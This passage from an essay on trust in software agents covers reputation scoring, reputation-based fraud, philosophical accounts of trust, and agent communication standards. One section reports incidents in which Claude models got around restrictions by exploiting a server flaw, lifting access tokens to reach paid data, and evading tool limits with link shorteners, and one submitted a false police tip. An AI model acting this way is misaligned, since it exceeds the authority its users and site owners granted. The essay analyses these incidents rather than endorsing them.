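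The method does assume that the trustee's chance of success is the same every time. Jøsang and Ismail relax this assumption with a forgetting factor between 0 and 1. Before adding a new result, the trustor multiplies the old counts by this factor, so older results count for less. With a factor of 0.9, the score of an agent that starts to fail after 25 successes drops to 0.56 after five failures, compared with 0.81 if the trustor forgets nothing. But forgetting also limits how confident the trustor can become. With the same factor, no run of successes can raise the score above 11/12, or about 0.92.

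### Reports from other agents

A trustor in a large market will have no experience of most of the agents she meets, so she needs to use other people's. In the beta system, she adds their counts to hers. Suppose the traveller's record with a booking agent is eight successes and two failures, and another customer reports ten successes and no failures. The total is 18 successes and 2 failures, and the score rises from 0.75 to 0.86. Adding the counts is valid only if the reports are independent, so she must not count the same experience twice when it reaches her by two routes.

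She may also doubt the customer who sent the report. Jøsang and Ismail discount a report according to the reporter's own record, in three steps:

1. They convert each record into a degree of belief, r / (r + s + 2), and a degree of uncertainty, 2 / (r + s + 2). If the customer also has a record of 8 and 2, the traveller's belief in the customer is 8/12, or 2/3. The report of ten successes expresses a belief of 10/12, or 5/6, in the booking agent.
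2. They multiply the two beliefs, which gives 5/9. Since the report mentions no failures, the remaining 4/9 is uncertainty.
3. They convert the result back into a count, which is twice the belief divided by the uncertainty: 2 × (5/9) / (4/9) = 2.5.

The ten reported successes therefore count as two and a half, and the booking agent scores 0.79 instead of 0.86. A report from a complete stranger counts for nothing, while one from a customer with a thousand successes and no failures counts almost in full.

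Jøsang and Ismail's marketplace discounts each report according to the reporter's record as a trading partner. This assumes that honest traders also make honest reviewers, but an agent that delivers what it sells may still run down its competitors. Research by Resnick and colleagues, cited in Yu and Singh's *Distributed Reputation Management for Electronic Commerce* (2002), gives some reason to doubt the assumption. It found that ratings on eBay were almost always positive and that buyers' and sellers' ratings of each other were highly correlated, which suggests that users were returning favours and retaliating. A buyer who expects retaliation has a reason not to report a bad sale.

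### Neutrality about other minds

A trustor may also find that someone else's report does not match her own experience. Many trust models treat the mismatch as a sign of dishonesty and reduce trust in the reporter. Gómez, Carbó and Benac Earle (2008), in *A cognitive trust and reputation model for the ART testbed*, think this is a mistake. The quality of things like books, films and leisure activities depends on taste, so an honest reporter may judge them differently. For example, a bargain hunter may sincerely recommend a cheap route that disappoints a traveller who hates changing planes.

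Gómez and colleagues therefore use the mismatch to correct an agent's later claims. Their model draws on the trustor's direct experience, on what agents advertise about themselves, and on what they say about one another. Suppose a seller has always advertised a quality of 0.9 and delivered 0.6. The average discrepancy is −0.3, so if the seller now advertises 0.7, the trustor expects 0.4. The trustor doesn't need to know whether the seller is lying, too optimistic or using a different scale.

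This helps when quality changes. An average of past experience would still be close to 0.6, but the trustor can learn of the decline from the corrected advertisement before she buys. The model of Gómez and colleagues also makes an agent that always exaggerates by the same amount as informative as an honest one, whereas Jøsang and Ismail's discounting in the beta system reduces the report of an agent with a terrible record to almost nothing.

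The trustor's confidence in each forecast rises with the number of past dealings and falls if the results vary a lot. Her overall estimate is an average of the three forecasts, with more weight on those she is more confident in. Her confidence also fades when no new information arrives, since what she knew about a partner goes out of date.

Gómez and colleagues tested the model in the painting-appraisal simulation that Hübner and colleagues also used. Their agent gave full marks to an opinion within 10% of a painting's true value, and none to one wrong by more than about 110% or 120%. A rival's stated certainty about its opinion served as its advertisement. The agent also had a measure of "curiosity", which rose when it knew little about the other agents or was dissatisfied with those it knew. Higher curiosity made it spend more on trying new partners.

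One version of the agent won the first Spanish competition in 2006. It ignored recommendations because each game had so few players that it could learn about them directly. Another version used recommendations and, in 2007, won a combined game with more than 20 entrants.

These wins show that a program can do well without deciding who is a liar, but they aren't strong evidence that neutrality was the reason. Gómez and colleagues think that the agent's way of exploring probably explains most of its success. They expected neutrality to help most when conditions change, but the competitions used a fairly stable version of the simulation. They report that the model beat other leading models in separate experiments with changing conditions.

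Their definition of trust also limits what the results can show. They say they focus on skill, and they define trust as the quality of service that one agent expects from another. The correction works for a liar if its lies are regular. It would fail against a rival that gives accurate opinions until it has won the trustor's confidence and then lies about the most valuable painting.

### Fifty honest sales

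Suppose a seller on an auction site completes 50 honest sales of $10 postcards. Its beta score is 51/52, or about 0.98. The seller then offers a painting for $5,000 to a buyer who values it at $5,500. The buyer could gain $500 or lose $5,000, so by Coleman's rule she should buy if the probability of delivery is above 0.91. She pays, expecting to gain $394 on average, but the seller sends nothing.

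The fraud lowers the seller's score only to 51/53, or 0.96, which is still high enough for the next buyer. If each buyer reports the fraud promptly and every later buyer follows the same rule, the seller can cheat five buyers in a row and take $25,000 before the score falls below 0.91.

Jøsang and Ismail describe a similar case on eBay, in which three men tried to sell a fake painting for $135,805. Two of them had built up good ratings by rating each other favourably and making honest sales. The buyer became suspicious, and the sale fell through just before completion. Jøsang and Ismail conclude that a reputation is an asset its owner can cash in through one large fraud.

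The beta score goes wrong because the seller's chance of delivering is not the same for every sale. Suppose that all sellers are competent, that nine in ten are honest at any price, and that one in ten is an opportunist who delivers only when cheating would gain less than a good reputation is worth. Both kinds deliver all 50 postcards, so the record gives the buyer no reason to change her estimate that this seller has a one in ten chance of being an opportunist. The probability that the painting will arrive is therefore 0.9, which gives her an expected loss of $50. Another 5,000 postcard sales would bring the beta score closer to 1, but the true probability would still be 0.9.

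Failures of ability usually follow a different pattern. If a booking agent misreads the date picker on 2% of cheap flights, it will probably misread it on about 2% of expensive ones, because the page is the same. Its failure rate should rise when the task gets harder, for instance on a trip with five stops, whereas a greedy agent's should rise with the commission, however easy the booking is. The trustor therefore can't predict how an agent will behave when the stakes change without knowing whether difficulty or temptation caused its past failures.

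A more detailed record can help with this. If an agent has failed on ten of its last 1,000 bookings, the traveller can check whether the failures were mostly on complicated trips or mostly on flights that paid a high commission. But this only works if the agent has already acted on a bad incentive a few times, and the postcard seller's record contained no failures to examine.

### Repairing the score

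Defenders of records can improve the score in several ways. Jøsang and Ismail use a forgetting factor to give recent results more weight. They also suggest giving valuable transactions more weight, so that an agent can't earn a high rating from trivial ones. The table applies both ideas to the postcard seller.

| Scoring rule | Score before the painting | Score after one fraud |
|---|---|---|
| Every sale counts equally | 0.98 | 0.96 |
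| Forgetting factor of 0.9 | 0.92 | 0.83 |
| Weight by value, with $10 counting as one sale | 0.98 | 0.09 |
| Weight by value, with $5,000 counting as one sale | 0.52 | 0.35 |

Forgetting protects later buyers, since one fraud is now enough to bring the score below 0.91, but the first buyer still goes ahead. It requires no assumption about motives, because it treats worse results the same way whether the agent's owner has become greedy or an airline has redesigned its website. The trustor does need some idea of how quickly agents change in order to choose the factor.

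Weighting sales by value would protect the first buyer only under the rule in the last row. Under that rule, the 50 postcards together count as a tenth of a sale, and the seller would need $45,000 of honest trade, or 4,500 postcards, before the buyer should risk $5,000. This makes the fraud much more expensive to prepare, at least if the postcard sales are real. Accomplices who "sell" each other expensive goods could still build a record for little more than the site's fees.

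This repair does assume something about motives. Posting a $5,000 painting is not a hundred times harder than posting a $50 one. If sellers failed only through lack of skill, their small sales would be good evidence about their large ones, and the last rule would discard most of that evidence. Discounting small sales so heavily makes sense only if the trustor thinks that larger sums tempt some sellers to cheat.

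Designers also have to decide how much a single bad result should matter. Gómez and colleagues describe two systems that handle this in opposite ways. In SPORAS, which is based on the rating of chess players, the scores of highly reputed agents change more slowly, and at the maximum score each change is half its normal size. An earlier model by Yu and Singh makes reputation hard to gain and easy to lose. The designers did not have to mention motives, but each rule works best under a particular view of why agents fail. The SPORAS rule suits failures of ability, because one bad result from an established expert is probably bad luck. Yu and Singh's rule suits failures of will, because one clear betrayal can reveal what an agent was prepared to do all along.

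Another option is to keep a separate score for each kind of task, as the appraisal agents did for each artistic period. With a separate score for expensive sales, the postcard seller would have had a stranger's score of 0.5, and the buyer would have known that it had no relevant record.

The categories are hard to choose. A trustor should group tasks by difficulty if she is worried about skill, or by how tempting they are if she is worried about loyalty. GPT-4o's behaviour with sponsors differed sharply between mathematics problems and payday loans, which shows how easily someone could pick the wrong grouping. Narrower categories also contain fewer results, so a trustor who divides the record finely to be safe will often have almost no evidence about the case in front of her.

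### A new name

Records can also change how agents behave. Jøsang, Ismail and Boyd (2007) call this a natural side effect of reputation systems, because parties who expect others to rate them have an incentive to behave well. The political scientist Robert Axelrod called the influence of future dealings on present behaviour "the shadow of the future".

Axelrod ran computer tournaments of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Ramchurn and colleagues recount that the most successful strategy was tit-for-tat, which cooperates on the first move and then copies the opponent's last move. It requires a memory of only one move and no theory of the opponent's mind. In a later simulation of sellers bidding for contracts, exploitative sellers learned to cooperate once their partners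 had switched to tit-for-tat.

This is perhaps the best argument for relying on records, because it suggests that a trustor can get good behaviour from a selfish agent without finding out that it is selfish. But it depends on the agent wanting future business and its partners recognising it when they meet again. Tit-for-tat always loses to a defector on the first move, so a defector who can return under a new name each time can exploit it at every meeting.

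The same problem affects the beta score. An agent with no successes and ten failures scores 1/12, or 0.08, and can raise this to 0.5 by registering again under a new name. Any agent with more failures than successes gains by doing this, so bad records tend to disappear from the market. Jøsang and Ismail set the problem aside by assuming that someone has authenticated every agent and that no agent can change its identity, which is a strong assumption for an open system.

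One remedy is to give newcomers a lower starting score. If they began with one imaginary success and nine imaginary failures, they would score 0.1, and a bad agent would gain almost nothing by taking a new name. But honest newcomers might then have trouble finding customers, and after eight good bookings and two bad ones, they would score 0.45 instead of 0.75.

References can make entry easier for newcomers. *An integrated trust and reputation model for open multi-agent systems* (Huynh, Jennings and Shadbolt, 2006) presents a model called FIRE, in which an agent can supply ratings from its past partners. Gómez and colleagues think the model's main limitation is its assumption that agents exchange information honestly. Dishonest partners could give a newcomer better ratings than it deserves.

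A market can also charge for entry, or hold a deposit that an agent loses if it cheats. The postcard seller could take $25,000 from five buyers, so the deposit would have to be about that large to outweigh the gain, and few honest postcard sellers could afford it. Deposits also depend on an assumption about motives, more obviously than any of the other repairs do. They deter an agent that wants money and can foresee losing it, but not one whose owner will pay to damage a competitor's market. They also don't make a clumsy agent more skilful.

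## The view that trusting motives is more than relying

If a seller would lose a $25,000 deposit by cheating, a buyer could count on it to deliver the painting even if it would gladly cheat her otherwise. Many philosophers would say that she relies on the seller but doesn't trust it. They treat trust as reliance plus something more, usually a fact about why the trustee acts or what it owes the trustor.

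In *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), Annette Baier distinguished trust from reliance by how people react when someone fails them. One of her examples is Immanuel Kant, who took his daily walk so punctually that his neighbours could use him as a clock. If he had overslept, they might have felt disappointed, but they couldn't have accused him of betraying them, because he didn't walk for their sake. A friend who promises to wake someone for an early flight and doesn't bother has betrayed that person.

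Reliance does not require certainty. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on trust, Richard Holton thinks that relying on something happening means planning on it. A traveller who reserves a hotel room in Mumbai before she has a ticket relies on her booking agent, even if she is nervous.

The betrayal test has some awkward cases. Parents sometimes leave teenagers in charge of the house, expecting that they may well abuse the privilege, in the hope of making them more responsible. Philosophers call this "therapeutic trust", and if the teenagers did abuse it, the parents would probably be disappointed but not betrayed. Accidents are also awkward for the test. If the friend's phone dies overnight, the traveller misses her flight but has no good reason to feel betrayed. So even between friends, the distinction between trust and reliance mostly concerns goal trust, because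 betrayal seems to require a failure of will, not just a lack of skill or bad luck.

### Goodwill, interest or commitment

On Baier's account, trusting someone means relying on their goodwill. Anyone who counts on a person's selfishness, ill will or indifferent habit is relying without trusting. Karen Jones, in *Trust as an Affective Attitude* (1996), added that the trustor expects the trustee to respond favourably to the thought that she is counting on them. Jones wanted to explain why trust can be unwelcome. People may object when others count on them, even though they rarely mind being thought well of.

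Critics replied that we often trust strangers without assuming that they wish us well. Goodwill may also not be enough for trust, since a confidence trickster relies on the victim's goodwill without trusting the victim. Jones later gave up the theory. She thought that goodwill leaves out too many trustworthy people if it means friendly feeling, and becomes a "meaningless catchall" if it covers every decent motive.

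Russell Hardin explained trust by the trustee's self-interest instead. In *Trust and Trustworthiness* (2002), which InterPARES Trust quotes, he wrote that a trustee values the relationship, so it has its own reasons to take the trustor's interests into account: "you encapsulate my interests in your own interests." This account suits commerce, where people may know little about each other except what each stands to gain. But an agent can want a relationship to continue for a bad reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia's counterexample is an employer who treats the women on his staff well only because he wants them around to fantasise about. He may be reliable for years, but the women would not call him trustworthy if they knew why.

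In *Trust, Distrust and Commitment* (2014), Katherine Hawley argues that to trust someone to do something is to believe that they have a commitment to do it and that they will do it. On her view, their motive doesn't matter. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* gives the example of a colleague who always brings too much lunch to work. Someone may come to rely on the leftovers, but the colleague has made no commitment to provide them and betrays nobody by bringing less. Hawley counts implicit and unwelcome commitments as well as promises, and the commitment need not be to the person who trusts. For example, a parent can trust their daughter's friend to drive her home from a party as the friend promised her.

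Hawley's theory also handles distrust better than Baier's. If trust is reliance on goodwill, as Baier holds, then distrust would involve expecting ill will, yet people distrust a careless colleague who means no harm. On Hawley's theory, they distrust the colleague because they believe the colleague has a commitment and don't expect the colleague to meet it.

The theory also has counterexamples. Andrew Kirton describes an enlisted sailor whose ship had sunk. The officers were fairly safe in lifeboats while the enlisted men were struggling in the water, so the sailor trusted the navy's rescuers to ignore their duty to save officers first. The rescuers followed their duty, and the sailor felt betrayed. Joshua Kelsall keeps the idea of commitment but denies that trust is a form of reliance, partly because he thinks the reliance view cannot explain how people trust each other again after a betrayal.

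The dispute is partly about a word, and goal trust can rest on any motive. Still, knowing an agent's motives helps a trustor judge whether its good record will hold in new situations. Suppose three booking agents have equally good records. One cares about the traveller, one wants her future business and one has signed a contract. If she says this is her last flight ever, the second agent loses its reason to treat her well. If she needs help that the contract doesn't cover, the third may refuse. The first would probably help in both cases, though it might override her instructions because it thinks it knows what is good for her.

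Knowing whether she would be entitled to feel betrayed does not improve this forecast. That question matters afterwards, when she decides whom to blame and whether an apology would help.

### The argument that trusting AI is a category error

In 2019 a group of experts appointed by the European Commission proposed that people should be able to trust AI technology itself, along with the organisations behind it. Ryan (2020), in *In AI We Trust*, replied that this makes no sense, because AI is not the kind of thing that anyone can trust. The argument has three steps:

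1. What separates trust from reliance is that the trustee acts from goodwill, or has a responsibility to the trustor that it can live up to or violate.
2. AI has no emotions, and nobody can hold it responsible for what it does.
3. Therefore people can rely on AI but cannot trust it.

Ryan reaches this conclusion by testing AI against each condition in a definition of trust. AI meets the first three, because people can be confident in it, believe it competent and be vulnerable to it, as a passenger is in a self-driving car. It fails the two that concern betrayal and motive. AI does meet all the requirements of "rational" accounts of trust, which disregard the trustee's motive, but Ryan thinks those accounts describe reliance rather than trust.

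Ryan also has a practical worry that if people talk about a trustworthy program, they may forget to ask about the company that built it. The expert group did include companies in its proposal, but a firm whose product has done damage has an interest in people blaming the product instead.

Stamatiou and Karakonstantis, in *Should You Trust Your Voice Assistant?*, reach the same conclusion about assistants such as Alexa and Siri. They begin with an American couple who sued Google after Google Maps directed them through a dangerous neighbourhood, where robbers attacked their rental car and seriously injured them. Navigation apps don't promise to protect drivers from robbers, so Stamatiou and Karakonstantis think the couple trusted the app in a way it could not merit. They go further than Ryan in finding it absurd to say that a person is vulnerable to an AI in the relevant sense, since that would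 mean accepting that the machine might betray her.

If the first step is right, the conclusion follows for any system without emotions or responsibility. But it may matter less than it seems to, because a traveller who gives up the word "trust" still has to distinguish an agent that gets stuck on a date picker from one that steers her to a sponsor's flight. The two failures need different remedies. Stamatiou and Karakonstantis describe AI systems as performing predetermined tasks on human instructions, which makes the second kind of failure hard to describe. Their description also fits current agents badly, since these agents choose many of their own steps.

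### Trust in the people behind the machine

Manzini and colleagues describe one reply, that we may trust an AI system in a derived sense by trusting the people who designed, tested or evaluated it. People have motives and can make commitments, so this avoids the category error. It also keeps responsibility with people, as Ryan wants.

This view raises the question of whether anyone can trust a company. Hawley doubted it. According to Bennett (2023), in *Trusting groups*, her main reason was that the distinction between trust and reliance does not apply to groups. Bennett thinks Hawley's arguments put the burden of proof on those who disagree, but defends group trust by appealing to commitments. This defence seems right for many everyday cases. A company can promise not to sell its customers' data, and customers who learn that it has done so feel betrayed in a way they wouldn't if a clock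 stopped.

Derived trust has a more serious limit. Agents that learn can depart from their developers' intentions, so the traveller has to trust both a company's motives and its skill at passing them on to the agent. It is also not always clear whose motives the traveller should examine, because one company may develop a model, another may turn it into an application, and a third may offer it to customers.

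Another reply is that many users know they are talking to a machine and still experience the relationship as one of trust. Manzini and colleagues think that the traditional philosophical view disregards this evidence. Ryan would call such trust misplaced. The fact that users feel it doesn't show that it is appropriate, but it does show who is at risk. Research that Manzini and colleagues cite suggests that human-like behaviour can make up for low reliability in users' eyes, so a developer could use such behaviour to win trust that its product's reliability doesn't justify.

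Stamatiou and Karakonstantis explain well why people take this attitude towards voice assistants in particular. An assistant does so many things that users would struggle to list what they rely on it for, so it seems more natural to say that they trust it. It also talks, often in an accent the user has chosen. And it usually states its answers flatly, so a driver who hears "turn left" isn't told the system's confidence that the road is open.

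Mona Simion and Christoph Kelp's account of trustworthiness relies on neither goodwill nor derived trust. *Beyond the algorithm* summarises their theory, which defines trustworthiness as a disposition to fulfil one's obligations and derives an AI's obligations from its functions. Some functions come from what the designer intended, and others from a history of successful performance. A diagnostic system strongly disposed to perform its function would be trustworthy, even without feelings. However, a designer may intend a function that the user would object to. If an airline builds a booking agent to sell its most expensive seats, an agent that reliably does so fulfils its design function, but the traveller would still have to ask whose purposes that function serves.

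Manzini and colleagues also question the critics' use of the word "reliance". Philosophers often say that to rely on something is to predict it from its past regularity, but AI systems may lack that regularity because they are complex and opaque, and can change as they learn. Manzini and colleagues therefore suggest that trust can apply because of this uncertainty, even if AI has no inner motives. However, uncertainty alone seems too weak a basis for trust, since farmers are uncertain about the rain but don't trust it.

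### Goals without a settled view of the mind

The philosopher Daniel Dennett provides a better basis in *The Intentional Stance* (1987). He describes three ways to predict what something will do. From the physical stance, an observer uses the laws of physics and the thing's material state. From the design stance, she assumes that it will work as designed, as people do when they set an alarm clock. From the intentional stance, she works out which beliefs and desires it ought to have, given its situation and purpose, and predicts that it will act rationally on them.

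Dennett's favourite example is a chess computer. Its opponent cannot trace its electrical states and may know nothing about its program, but she can predict that it will recapture her queen by assuming that it wants to win and knows the rules. She doesn't have to decide whether it is conscious or really wants anything.

The traveller can treat a booking agent in the same way. If it is trying to save her money, it should recommend the cheap flight whoever pays commission. If it is trying to earn commission, its advice should change when the sponsor changes. She can test these predictions without a theory of machine minds. In this sense an agent's goals can fit or conflict with hers, although the intentional stance doesn't show that a machine can betray anyone. Goal trust makes sense even if Ryan is right that AI has no emotions and bears no responsibility.

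Dennett argued that anything whose behaviour this strategy predicts reliably and extensively has beliefs in the full sense, because there is nothing more to having beliefs than being predictable in this way. Many philosophers reject that, but a person can use the strategy without accepting his account of why it works.

The stance is useful only to the extent that it predicts behavior accurately. Taking it means assuming that the system acts more or less rationally, so a clumsy agent may appear to want something strange. It is also less useful for agents like the models in the flight test, whose apparent goal changed when the user asked for a comparison table.

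### Evidence about the assistant and its developer

Manzini and colleagues ask when a user has good reason to trust an AI assistant, and they apply their test of competence and alignment separately to the assistant and its developer. They don't need to claim that the assistant has a mind, and they concede that it "cannot truly betray human trust".

| | Competence may fail | Alignment may fail |
|---|---|---|
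| Assistant | It gives convincing but false advice about the user's finances. | It departs from what its developer intended and from what the user wants. |
| Developer | The company can't provide the safety that users expect. | The company profits from recommendations that don't serve users. |

An assistant's capability depends on its developer's skill, while its alignment depends on the developer's motives and commitments as well as the skill to give it suitable goals. Manzini and colleagues imagine a medical assistant whose developer trained it on a Reddit forum where amateurs discuss their health. Even if the developer sincerely wants to help patients, the assistant will probably give advice that sounds compelling but is unsafe.

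Their example of bad alignment in the developer is closer to the traveller's problem. A user thinks of the assistant as a friend who books holidays to suit her, but its designers have made it favour hotels and airlines that paid for access. The assistant does exactly what its developer wants, so it would pass a test of whether it follows its developer's intentions.

They want evidence at three levels. The first is the assistant's design, including research on keeping its goals in line with what its developers intend, and tests of how it affects its users. The second is the developer's conduct as an organisation. The third is outside governance, meaning rules and independent bodies that can check both. Users often can't learn a company's motives, just as patients may know nothing about the private values of hospital staff. They can still have what some philosophers call confidence, which rests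 on professional standards, certificates and laws.

This list of checks is sensible, and it corrects the habit of testing only what a system can do. But the two columns need different evidence, and the account gives better guidance on where to look than on how to interpret the findings. A company can show that an assistant answers medical questions correctly by testing it on them, but it is harder to show that the assistant will respect a patient's interests when they conflict with its developer's. Manzini and colleagues accept that documents about such measures are only a signal of trustworthiness, because some uncertainty about an autonomous assistant will always remain.

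They also point out that evidence goes out of date. An update can give an assistant new abilities, such as making payments or imitating the user's voice on the phone. A user who had good reason to trust the old version with her calendar may know little about the new one.

### When a capable agent oversteps

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes several failures that did not come from a lack of ability. During tests and in the company's own work, its Claude models took actions on real websites that no one had intended. Some exploited a software flaw, submitted sensitive forms, or reached data that required an access token or a fee. Others used link-shortening services to get around limits on a web-fetching tool. Anthropic judged the effects minimal.

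Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* reports that in one test, Claude Mythos Preview ran into an error while using a university's public analysis tool. The model found a script on the university's server that would return any file on request, and used it to get the script's own code. The code had a flaw that let the model run commands on the server, and the model used the flaw to finish its calculations. In another test, Claude Mythos 5 took working access tokens from a settings file that a local government's property map sends to every browser, then queried the map's server directly for data that the public normally has to pay for.

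A less skilful agent would have stopped at the error message. Anthropic calls most of the behaviour "persistence", which it defines as working around a restriction instead of stopping when Claude cannot complete a task as given (quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website*, 2026). The model pursued the goal that its user had set, but it gave too little weight to limits that the user, or the owner of the server, would have expected it to respect.

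*Assistant or Actor?* (2026), a study of students who used a general-purpose AI agent, places this difference within the model of ability, benevolence and integrity. Ability covers the quality of an agent's output, and integrity covers its respect for the limits of its authority. An agent may be strong in one and weak in the other. A user can judge whether software's advice is correct, but when the software sends emails or changes files, she also has to ask whether it should have acted at all.

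Other cases look more like mistakes, which count against a model's capability rather than its goals. In one test, Claude Haiku 4.5 had instructions to stop before the final submission of a form, but submitted it several times because, according to Search Engine Journal, it expected another confirmation page. An unreleased model submitted a real government form after the practice copy failed to load or the model closed it by accident.

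The hardest case to classify involved Claude Haiku 4.5, which was assigned to make up and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On a police page about an unsolved homicide in Philadelphia, it submitted a tip saying that the sender remembered seeing someone who matched the description, although the page described no suspect. Its instructions ruled out logging in and sharing personal information, but didn't cover submitting forms. The website marked the tip as spam, and it never reached investigators.

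A person who sent that message would almost certainly be lying. Based on the transcript, Anthropic thinks the model was producing sample content and not trying to deceive anyone, but says this view may change. iXBT's *Anthropic рассказала как ИИ-агент отправлял ложные доносы в полицию* (2026), a Russian news report, adds Anthropic's warning that nobody can reliably establish a model's motives from the model's own explanations. So even the developer, with the transcript and access to the model, offers only a provisional reading of its motive.

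The police directed their anger at the company. They called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable" and said that technology companies must prevent such submissions. This fits the idea that resentment belongs with the people behind a machine, who can have duties and neglect them.

Anthropic's remedies also follow Castelfranchi and Falcone's recommended division between a trustee and its surroundings. To change the models' dispositions, the company is revising its training so that it doesn't reward them for getting around restrictions. To make the surroundings safer, it cut off live internet access in all its internal evaluations and added systems to detect such actions. Neither remedy would make Haiku better at recognising a final confirmation page.

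### Whether people judge the two differently

Psychologists have found that people weigh evidence about honesty differently from evidence about skill. Reeder and Brewer (1979) offered an explanation in *A Schematic Model of Dispositional Attribution in Interpersonal Perception*. People assume that a skilled person can sometimes perform badly, perhaps because of tiredness or lack of effort, but that an unskilled person can't perform well, so they treat one excellent performance as strong evidence of skill. They assume the reverse about morality. They think a dishonest person can act honestly whenever it is convenient, but an honest person will not act dishonestly, so they treat one dishonest act as strong evidence of bad character.

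An example with invented figures shows why this can be reasonable. Suppose an observer initially thinks a stranger is equally likely to be honest or dishonest, and equally likely to be skilled or unskilled.

| What the observer sees | How likely from an honest or skilled person | How likely from a dishonest or unskilled person | Her new belief that the person is honest or skilled |
|---|---|---|---|
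| An honest act, with little to gain by lying | 0.99 | 0.80 | 55% |
| A dishonest act in the same situation | 0.01 | 0.20 | 5% |
| A success at a very hard task | 0.20 | 0.01 | 95% |
| A failure at the same task | 0.80 | 0.99 | 45% |

The honest act and the failure barely move her estimate from 50%, while the lie and the success each make her nearly certain. A basic beta score can't reproduce this difference because it gives a success and a failure the same weight.

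But the asymmetry depends on the situation as much as on the trait. If a task is so easy that skilled people succeed 99% of the time and unskilled people 80%, failure is stronger evidence about skill than success, just as a dishonest act is usually stronger evidence about honesty than an honest one. If a dishonest seller would deliver a $5,000 painting only 1% of the time and an honest one 99%, a single delivery would raise the buyer's belief in the seller's honesty from 50% to 99%. People who always treat good conduct as weak evidence would raise their belief too little in this case.

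Skowronski and Carlston (1987) tested the idea in *Social Judgment and Social Memory*. Participants judged people from descriptions of honest, dishonest, intelligent and unintelligent behaviour. Bad behaviour carried more weight than good in judgements of morality, but less in judgements of ability. This counts against the simpler theory that people always pay more attention to negative information.

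The same difference seems to affect how people recover trust. In *Removing the Shadow of Suspicion* (2004), Kim, Ferrin and colleagues had participants act as managers and watch a recorded interview with a woman applying for an accounting job. Participants learned that she had been accused of filing an incorrect tax return in her previous job. Some were told the accusation was that she didn't know the tax rules well enough, and others that she had knowingly broken them to please a client. She either apologised or denied responsibility.

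Kim and colleagues found that an apology restored trust better than a denial when the charge concerned competence, but the reverse was true when it concerned integrity. Someone who apologizes admits guilt but also promises to improve. People readily believe that an accountant can learn the tax rules, whereas an admission of dishonesty seems to confirm something lasting about her. Denial is still risky, because the study also found that trust recovered better after an apology than after a denial if later evidence showed that the accused was guilty. The study used an imagined hiring decision, which doesn't show how people would treat someone who had actually cost them money.

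These experiments separate the two kinds of evidence by design. In ordinary life they come mixed together, and people might form one general impression and use it for everything. *Trust, Trustworthiness, and Trust Propensity* (Colquitt, Scott and LePine, 2007), a meta-analysis of 132 independent samples, found that ability, benevolence and integrity each predicted trust after controlling for the other two. So people who think equally well of a manager's ability may trust that manager to different degrees, depending on what they think of the manager's intentions. These were mostly correlations between ratings, however, so trust could also have influenced how people rated ability, benevolence and integrity.

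Recent studies of AI often measure the two separately, though their questions sometimes mix them. *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (2026) had participants rate an advisor who drew up a course schedule for them. The questions about expertise covered competence, experience and qualifications, and those about integrity covered sincerity, honesty and selfishness. But the expertise questions also covered how much the advisor had helped or hindered the process, and an expert advisor can hinder someone on purpose.

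*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) measured moral trust, with items such as truthfulness and goodwill, separately from performance trust, with items such as being capable and meticulous. In two experiments with 1,604 participants, people trusted a model more when it took the user's side in a personal conflict. Such agreement is poor evidence of either skill or goodwill, because a model that flatters everyone would agree with the user whether or not the user was right.

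Mao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Do Capability Cues Travel?*, tested whether a display of ability affects both kinds of trust. They randomly assigned 270 American Reddit users to see an assistant built into the platform that displayed either one function or three, with or without a short rationale. Those who saw three functions noticed that the assistant could do more, but no other direct effect remained statistically significant after a correction for the number of outcomes tested. The longer list of functions therefore did not clearly increase trust in the assistant's ability, integrity or benevolence.

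However, participants who thought the assistant was more intelligent also tended to rate it as more able, benevolent and honest. Among those who thought it equally intelligent, people who saw it as more human-like rated it as more benevolent, but not reliably as more able or honest. Mao and colleagues measured these impressions at the same time, so they can't tell which came first. If a human-like manner does make people think an assistant is benevolent, a developer could increase trust in its goals by changing how it talks, without changing what it does.

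## The view that open systems should rest on public commitments

Hawley's idea that trust concerns a trustee's commitments, whatever its motives, has a counterpart in computer science. Some researchers think agents in an open system shouldn't have to judge each other's goals. They would instead give every message a public meaning. An agent that promises a ticket would then be committed to providing one, and anyone who sees the messages could check whether it does. This approach came out of a 1990s dispute over the languages software agents use to communicate.

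### What the sender has to believe

An agent communication language has a few types of message, such as "inform", "request" and "propose", which agents can fill with any content. If agents from different builders are to understand each other, someone has to define what it means to send each type. The best-known definitions come from the Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA), an association of companies and universities. In the version that became its standard, FIPA (2002) allows an agent i to inform an agent j of something only if:

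1. i believes it;
2. i intends j to come to believe it;
3. i does not already believe that j knows whether it is true.

The first is a sincerity condition, and it binds every agent that uses the message type. Many of the other types build on "inform". In one of FIPA's examples, an agent proposes to sell 50 boxes of plums for $5. Formally, this offer is a report about the seller's future state of mind, because the seller informs the buyer that it will intend to sell the plums once the buyer wants it to and they have agreed on the price.

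The FIPA standard requires agents to be sincere but leaves the receiver to work out whether they are. According to the standard, whether the receiver believes a message depends on its trust in the sender's "sincerity and reliability", which are close to goal trust and capability trust.

The textbook *Multiagent Systems* traces this way of defining messages partly to programs that helped people search a database or book a train ticket. Designers of such programs could assume that users were sincere, because people gain nothing by lying to a booking system about where they want to go, whereas a seller's agent may gain a great deal by lying to a buyer's agent.

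### Proving that a program believes something

A standard is of little use if nobody can tell who follows it. Wooldridge (1999), in *Verifying that Agents Implement a Communication Language*, describes the problem of testing whether a program always follows a language's definitions when using it. If the language requires a sender to believe what it says, the tester has to prove that the program has that belief. Software engineers can prove many things about programs, such as that a variable never exceeds 10, but Wooldridge pointed out that nobody knew how to attribute beliefs of FIPA's kind to an arbitrary program. A tester could look up the beliefs of a system like the one at Sydney airport if its programmers stored them in a database, but most programs have no such database.

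Wooldridge then showed what a tester can verify if the language uses knowledge, a simpler notion than belief. A program's state consists of the contents of its memory and the line it has reached. The program "knows" something if it is true whenever the program is in its current state. For example, a program whose variable x holds 7 knows that x is greater than 6. In his language, an agent may inform others only of what it knows in this sense.

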